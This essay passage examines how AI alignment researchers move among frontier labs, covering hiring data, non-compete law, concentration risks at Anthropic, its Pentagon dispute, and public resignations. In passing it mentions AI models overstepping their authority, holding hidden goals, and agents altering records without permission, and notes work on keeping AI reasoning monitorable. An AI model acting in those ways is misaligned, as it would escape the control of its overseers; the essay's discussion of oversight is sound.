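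In September 2026, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that can hold back a model's release. The role does not add to OpenAI's alignment staff, but it may give him more say over releases than most of that staff have.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. In a published letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He had been spreading a safety practice between labs without changing jobs, so a table of researchers' moves would not show what was lost when he was dismissed.

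### Flows of all technical staff

Two data companies have measured movement between labs on a larger scale. Their figures cover technical staff in general, so they aren't evidence of how safety researchers behave.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found from LinkedIn profiles that in 2023 and 2024 engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one. The firm also measured how many employees were still at each company two years after they were hired.

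| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Anthropic's retention was hardly better than Google DeepMind's, even though far more people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic than back. SignalFire suggested some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff. For example, if eight people leave a lab of 2,000 for a lab of 500 and one goes the other way, staff at the larger lab are only twice as likely to make the move. LinkedIn profiles can also be out of date. The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), doesn't update the ratios.

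Zeki Data, a British firm, made a more recent count, which Nolan reported in August 2026. The firm used public information about 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

Zeki also compared hires with departures at each company. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

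These ratios depend heavily on growth, so two labs that keep their existing staff equally well can have very different ratios. Suppose each starts the year with 100 researchers and loses 10. If one ends the year with 200 and the other with 110, the first hired 110, a ratio of 11 to 1, and the second hired 20, a ratio of 2 to 1. Zeki put Anthropic's annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152 per cent since 2022, against 27 per cent for Google DeepMind, so growth probably explains much of the gap between their ratios.

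Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because they had large cash offers, were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race, or wanted shares in companies about to go public. Safety researchers can want those shares too, so moves to Anthropic don't measure how highly researchers rate its safety culture, although Xu was probably right that the culture attracts some of them.

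### What engineers take with them

Studies of the semiconductor industry give better evidence that people take knowledge with them when they move. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced where later patents citing important semiconductor patents came from. It compared them with similar patents that didn't cite the important ones, to test whether knowledge stayed in a region more than the location of the industry would explain.

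Almeida and Kogut found that knowledge spread locally in only some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley. They then traced the careers of major patent holders and found that this happened where engineers moved between firms. Most leading AI labs have offices in and around San Francisco, so moves between them probably spread knowledge in much the same way. But the same engineers may also meet at parties or share former classmates, and patent citations can't show whether knowledge spread through those contacts or through job moves.

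Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) asked when hiring someone teaches a firm the most. Their study, *Learning-by-Hiring*, used the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer in three circumstances:

- the employer was less tied to its own earlier technology
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew
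- the engineer worked outside the employer's main technical areas

This suggests that an interpretability researcher would teach more to a lab with little interpretability work than to one with a large team. Most of the moves to Anthropic since 2024 have brought alignment experts to a lab that already had many. These experts may have been productive there, but they probably taught their new colleagues less than they would have taught people at Meta or xAI.

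Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity seems to favor spreading researchers across labs, since a firm needs some knowledge of a field to use what others discover. A lab can gain that knowledge by hiring, but not from a published paper. A single new hire may still fail if no colleague understands her work, so a lab with no alignment researchers might do better to hire three or four who have worked together.

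Patents are a poor proxy for alignment research. A patent is public, while a lab's most useful knowledge may be that a promising training method failed and isn't worth trying again. Engineers can remember such lessons, but the law limits what they can share. In a lawsuit mentioned by PYMNTS, Apple accuses OpenAI and two of its employees of stealing trade secrets. A cautious safety researcher may tell her new colleagues less than she knows, even when secrecy protects no one.

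### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. Fortune (2025) described AI companies using strict ones, along with very high pay, to keep their researchers. Google DeepMind's reportedly last six to twelve months. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable, so it can delay a London employee's move to a rival. California voids nearly all of them, so most OpenAI and Anthropic employees can join a rival immediately.

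In 1985 Michigan repealed a ban on non-compete agreements, apparently without meaning to. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that still didn't enforce the agreements. Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialisms, which many alignment researchers also have.

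Hawaii did the opposite in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with similar ones elsewhere and found that mobility rose by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. Both studies suggest that non-competes matter, but that most people who want to move eventually do.

The delay could do more harm in AI than it did in Michigan. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge of her old lab's models may be of little use because the lab has replaced them. She may also go to a university or a non-profit instead of waiting. *The Firm Strikes Back* (Marx, 2011) surveyed 1,029 engineers and interviewed 52 patent holders, and found that some people with non-competes left their technical field to avoid a lawsuit. Exempting safety researchers from non-competes would make it easier for safety methods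 to spread, and a lab could still apply the agreements to people who build its products.

### Why the moves are weak evidence

Very few alignment researchers move between labs. If a tenth of the 30 that McAleese counted at Google DeepMind leave in a year, and a quarter of those go to Anthropic, as in Zeki's figures for all technical staff, then less than one person a year makes that move. The press is also likely to miss junior researchers who move, so the known cases are mostly leaders, whose influence may differ from that of other researchers.

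Researchers also choose when and where to move. A researcher may leave because her lab has stopped supporting her work. If the lab then does less safety research, her departure looks like the cause, although the decline had already begun. She may choose a new lab because it is about to expand safety research, which makes her arrival look more useful than it was. Waldinger avoided this problem by studying scholars whom the Nazi government dismissed for reasons unrelated to their research. The OpenAI dismissals can't be used this way, because both sides say the three were dismissed over how they did their jobs.

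The effects of these moves are hard to isolate because other changes happened at the same time. Leike left OpenAI within months of a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, during a dispute over compute and a rush to release products. There are only a handful of labs, and no other lab went through the same events but kept its head of alignment. Secrecy also hides much of the information needed to compare labs. A newcomer's greatest contribution could be a test that stopped a dangerous training run, and she and her employer might never mention it.

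Better data would start with a dated list of each lab's safety staff, recording their roles and where they worked before and afterwards. Labs could give it to a trusted outside body without publishing names. The same body could ask everyone who leaves the same questions in confidence, and ask people who turned down an offer why they stayed. It would also need to know when each lab first used a particular safety method, to check whether the lab adopted it after someone who knew it arrived.

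Outside assessors who already work inside labs might collect some of this, but they would need broader permission to report it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

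Non-competes could help separate a researcher's effect from other changes that happen when she moves. Someone leaving Google DeepMind's London office may have to wait up to a year before joining a rival, while a colleague leaving its California office can start immediately. If new employers adopted methods soon after researchers arrived, rather than soon after they resigned from their old labs, that would suggest the researchers brought the methods with them. Convincing evidence would require dozens of such moves, and only the labs know whether there have been that many.

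## Risks of relying on one company, and risks of staffing every company

The formula with sixty researchers left out the harm either arrangement could do. Joe Carlsmith considered that harm in November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. One argument against joining was that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the safety community's talent.

Carlsmith described several risks of concentrating alignment researchers at Anthropic. Researchers might fall into groupthink, or hesitate to criticise a company that employs them and their friends. A job there might bring too much status. Some people would do more good elsewhere, and the field would depend heavily on what happened to one company. He thought the concern was real but joined anyway, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration. The work suited his background,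 and he expected to do it better at Anthropic than anywhere else. He also wanted to see frontier AI development up close after years of writing about it from a distance.

That decision is reasonable for someone with an unusual skill and a particular job in mind, but it is much less useful to an interpretability researcher who could do similar work at Google DeepMind.

### Groupthink and status

People who work and socialise together come to share assumptions, and a mistaken one can last a long time if nobody nearby has reason to doubt it. When one company employs much of a field, few people outside the company know enough to correct such mistakes.

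Carlsmith had heard that Anthropic's staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of profit and how much protection its Responsible Scaling Policy would give, and that its leaders encouraged this overconfidence. He couldn't judge these reports from outside and planned to see for himself. Three months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so anybody who had relied on that pledge was overconfident. But no one has surveyed the staff to find out how many had, and employees of other labs may be just as wrong about their own companies.

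If the most admired researchers work at Anthropic, people may treat an offer from Anthropic as proof of ability, and newcomers may accept one for the status without asking where they would be most useful. Xu's secondhand report that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind is consistent with this, though they could also have had good reasons to prefer Anthropic.

### Shares, confidentiality and criticism

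Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a researcher who reports a fault serious enough to delay a model could reduce her own wealth. The company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, and according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, its shares rose from $83 to $97.17 on the first day. Someone with 10,000 shares gained about $142,000 on paper that day, and bad news about a model could cause a loss of the same size.

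A reader asked Carlsmith why someone whose job might involve judging Claude's safety would accept shares. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would take them for now and might give them up later. He wanted the money for donations and for his own security and family. Another Anthropic employee said he didn't notice his shares influencing him when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly. Somebody replied, correctly, that people aren't aware of everything that sways them, so his testimony is weak evidence. The employee thought that his friends, his status and his fear of saying something wrong biased him far more than his shares did. If so, paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove only a small part of the bias.

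Concentration makes this conflict worse because it gives researchers the same bias. Employees of one lab have no financial reason to overlook flaws in a competitor's model, so someone at OpenAI can
 judge Claude without that conflict. If most of the field's best researchers own Anthropic shares, fewer people can judge Anthropic without a financial stake in the answer.

The bias could also reach people who have never worked at Anthropic. One employee wrote that Anthropic matches early employees' charitable donations three to one, on up to half of their shares, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $4 million in shares could therefore give away $2 million and have the company add $6 million. Non-profits that study AI risk are natural recipients. A fall in Anthropic's share price could then cut their budgets, which is awkward for organisations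 that are supposed to criticise the company. There's no evidence that any of them has softened its criticism for this reason.

Confidentiality limits what employees can say even if money doesn't influence them. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, but may otherwise write what he likes about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. These terms are generous for a company employee, but they still give Anthropic control over what he publishes on the subject where he will have the most inside knowledge. He also expected informal pressure and being busy to reduce how much he wrote. A new graduate without his reputation would probably find it harder to get the same terms.

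Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, in which people promised not to criticise the company. Carlsmith thought this was bad, and noted that a comment on Anthropic's behalf had described the agreements misleadingly before its author clarified it. Anthropic has since stopped using the agreements and no longer enforces the old ones. While they were in force, outsiders could easily have mistaken a former employee's silence for approval.

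OpenAI used such agreements too, so spreading researchers across labs doesn't guarantee that they can speak, but it keeps any single contract from covering most of them. A promise not to criticise Anthropic has much less effect if half the people who understand its models work elsewhere.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

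The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designations let the government bar its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

In August a judge in California struck down one designation, which she considered unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different outcomes mainly to the wording of the laws. The California case depended on whether an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers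 manipulation by any person. The Washington majority also found that the order was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy on safety.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

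Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure, and the company has an incentive to overstate it. Less than two months after losing the appeal, it still raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, more than any company before it. There is no public sign that it dismissed alignment researchers or cut their compute. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's leadership crisis in 2023 and 2024 damaged its alignment team more than the Pentagon's actions damaged Anthropic's.

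In June the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A broader order that also barred a company's own staff from running a model would stop every experiment on that model, but researchers at other labs could continue theirs.

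Spreading researchers across labs makes some loss more likely but a total loss much less likely. Suppose each lab has a 10 per cent chance of a shock that ends its safety work. If sixty researchers all work at one lab, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all of them. If thirty work at each of two labs and the shocks are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance of losing thirty and a 1 per cent chance of losing all sixty. The expected loss is six researchers either way, so spreading is better if losing everyone is more than twice as bad as losing half. It seems to be, since the remaining thirty could train newcomers and keep the most important projects going.

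The calculation probably overstates the danger in one respect, because researchers who lose their jobs can find new ones. A shock to their employer would more likely disrupt their work for months than end sixty careers.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also understate the danger of relying on one company. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the government could use its model. A company with firm principles is likely both to attract alignment researchers and to end up in such conflicts, so the employer these researchers prefer may face more of these shocks than its rivals. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Other labs may therefore become more cautious about setting limits, wherever the researchers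 work.

Relying on one company also carries a political risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. If officials come to see AI safety as Anthropic's cause, they may dismiss safety warnings even from researchers unconnected to the company.

### What it costs to staff every lab

Some of the people sent to a careless lab will achieve very little, for the reasons that Shlegeris and Shah discussed. They may also adopt the company's views. Carlsmith worried that working at Anthropic would alter his views, since people absorb the opinions around them. This is more likely for someone who is the only worried person on her team, and the opinions she absorbs will be less careful. Sending several people together, with friends outside the company, should help.

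Employing alignment researchers can also make a company look safer than it is. A lab with three respected alignment researchers can mention them to recruits, customers and politicians, even if it ignores their recommendations. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing a long list of his disagreements with Anthropic. He wrote that the kind of technology it builds has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Few new employees publish such disagreements, so most people know only that they joined.

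Nobody seems to have measured how much respectability a lab gains by hiring safety staff. The gain is probably small for a company that already has dozens. A careless lab's first few safety hires could improve its image more, but they also have the best chance of improving its models. Before accepting, they could ask for the right to say so publicly if they leave because the company won't act on their work.

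Safety work can also help a lab build more capable products, as RLHF did. Spreading alignment researchers across labs therefore gives more companies this help, including some that would otherwise have fallen behind. This matters most for unpublished methods that researchers know from experience, because any lab with good engineers can use a published method, even if it employs no alignment researchers.

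### The argument against working at any lab

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post probably from early 2024, that such research does more harm than good at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, none of these labs should have any alignment researchers.

Ellen predicts that general safety methods will never catch up with the models, because other engineers keep making them more complicated and connecting them to more of the outside world. In the meantime, he argues, the tools that safety researchers build for inspecting and steering models help the company sell them, and their studies of dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build those abilities. The company can also order safety researchers to do other work. Ellen had heard third-hand, but couldn't confirm, that managers at Google were making DeepMind's safety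 researchers spend some of their time on Gemini. He adds that a safety team helps the company recruit idealists and reassure governments.

Most of this argument depends on the prediction that safety methods can never catch up. If that is right, the methods have only side effects, which are mostly bad, but if they might catch up, the harm has to be weighed against a potentially large benefit. RLHF is evidence for his claim about side effects, but a rumour is poor evidence that labs routinely reassign safety researchers.

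The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at these labs, disagreed with Ellen. One of its staff replied that working at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Ellen objected that many people go straight from the listing to the application and never read the organisation's warnings about the labs. He had also complained about particular listings, and 80,000 Hours had removed one because it seemed that the job might focus more on making models capable than the original posting had suggested.

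The best reply came from a commenter, who pointed out that if a safety-minded researcher turns the job down, a less skilled and less concerned person will take it. The effect of her joining is then

effect = (b − h) − q(b′ − h′)

where b is the good she would do in the job and h the harm, b′ and h′ are the same for the person who would replace her, and q is the chance that the lab finds a replacement. Suppose she would do 2 units of good and 3 of harm, while the replacement would do 1 of good and the same 3 of harm. If nobody else would take the job, she does a net harm of 1 by joining. If somebody certainly would, she does a net good of 1, because the harm happens anyway. She breaks even when q is one half.

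Ellen answered that people shouldn't consider this individually. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community might try to restrict them. In the formula, a joint refusal lowers q, since a lab can easily replace one alignment researcher but would struggle to replace fifty from such a small field. The commenter's reply is therefore strong advice for a single researcher with an offer, but weaker advice for a funder or training programme that influences dozens of careers.

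But a boycott would be worth it only if it slowed the labs down. If it only removed the people who test models, the labs would keep releasing models but know less about their faults. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because somebody had tested whether it stayed within its authority. Nobody has shown that a boycott by safety staff would slow a company with thousands of other employees, so Ellen's case for one is unconvincing, at least for jobs that mainly involve finding and fixing faults.

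Carlsmith took a similar view of individual jobs. He thinks an employee should expect, roughly, to strengthen whatever her company is already doing, but that her own work can be an exception even if the company does harm overall. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. One reader complained that he had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to oppose the labs from outside and work for an international treaty.

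### Non-profits and government institutes

Xu thought that whether to work at a lab at all was probably a bigger choice than which lab to join. Working at a lab differs from working elsewhere more than labs differ from each other, in most respects that affect a researcher's work.

| | Frontier lab | Non-profit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Part of the job | When a lab agrees | When a lab agrees or a law requires it |
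| Who pays | The company | Mostly donors | Taxpayers |
| Who can limit what she publishes | Her employer | Labs that give access, and sometimes donors | Ministers, and labs that give access |
| Power to change a model | Direct, if colleagues cooperate | Through advice and publicity | Through advice, and regulation if the law allows |

An outside researcher can more easily tell the public that a model is dangerous, but somebody at the lab has to fix it. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was more believable than a report by OpenAI's employees alone would have been, because OpenAI had an interest in the result. But METR still needed OpenAI's cooperation and a contact inside the company, so it would have achieved less if every alignment researcher had left for a non-profit.

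Outside organisations also partly protect against the dangers of concentration. Their staff aren't paid in shares of the lab they assess, and a shock to Anthropic wouldn't directly stop their work. This protection is weaker if Anthropic's employees fund them or if they fear losing access to its models. A government institute avoids the funding problem but can lose its budget or independence when ministers change their minds.

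Donors have a strong reason to put their money outside the labs, even if many individual researchers should work inside them. Labs will hire good alignment researchers without donors' help, but independent evaluators may not exist unless somebody pays for them. Donors might get more people into labs for the same money, though, because they would pay only for training and the lab would pay the salary. A commenter on Carlsmith's post estimated that Anthropic offers mid-level researchers around $550,000 a year. Donors have to cover the whole salary of anyone they persuade to join a non-profit.

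*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* argues that safety experts should also work at banks, hospitals and software companies, because many failures appear only when a model has access to real data and permissions. Its author, who works at a software company, compares AI with industries such as aviation, where airlines must manage safety even though they didn't build the aircraft. Since 2011, American bank regulators have likewise expected banks to have their financial models checked by informed people who are independent of the developers, even when the models come from a supplier.

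This is a good argument for hiring more safety staff in general, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide alignment researchers among labs, because the two groups need different skills. A hospital can stop an AI agent from changing patients' records without permission, but it can't find out whether the underlying model has a hidden goal or retrain it if it does. The author accepts that interpretability research, for example, needs access to model internals and checkpoints that mostly only labs have.

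### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety. He posted that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

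Coxon's case shows some of the financial pressure on such people. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He gave up money by leaving, but less than a colleague with several years of unsold shares would put at risk by harming the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly.

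Two current Anthropic employees said publicly that they agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Critics of concentration fear that people in his position will stay silent. The Next Web quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

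Someone with a senior job at the favoured lab can still issue an alarming public warning in his own name. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the worry about silence. But it is a fairly easy test, because Anthropic's leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic, and Hubinger defended the company's intentions in the same post. A harder test would be an employee who says that a particular model is unsafe while her managers are preparing to release it. She would need to reveal confidential information to make her case publicly, and if she only complained internally, the public would never know.

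Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure would lead it to cut corners later. In *'Gambling with our lives'*, published in The Indian Express, he says that people at OpenAI often haven't taken in how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it and continue because they think a less careful company would otherwise get there first. He also claims that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. If so, Hubinger's frankness is unusual, and the public still hears a milder version of what insiders think.

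Mrinank Sharma, the former head of safeguards research at Anthropic, probably knew more about its safeguards than Coxon did. Yet his public resignation letter was so vague that PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* treated it largely as a joke. He may have had no specific complaint, or one he couldn't or didn't want to share. Outsiders can't tell which, and more resignations with general warnings won't change that.

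A warning from Anthropic gets attention. Axios called Coxon's departure particularly striking because people see the company as more cautious than its rivals. But sceptics have a reason to doubt warnings from people who work there, since many suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon felt he had to say that his post was "not a marketing stunt". Researchers at universities or government institutes are less open to that suspicion, but they may not have seen the models that worry researchers at the lab. The public will hear specific and believable warnings only if people inside the lab are free to share evidence and outsiders can check it.
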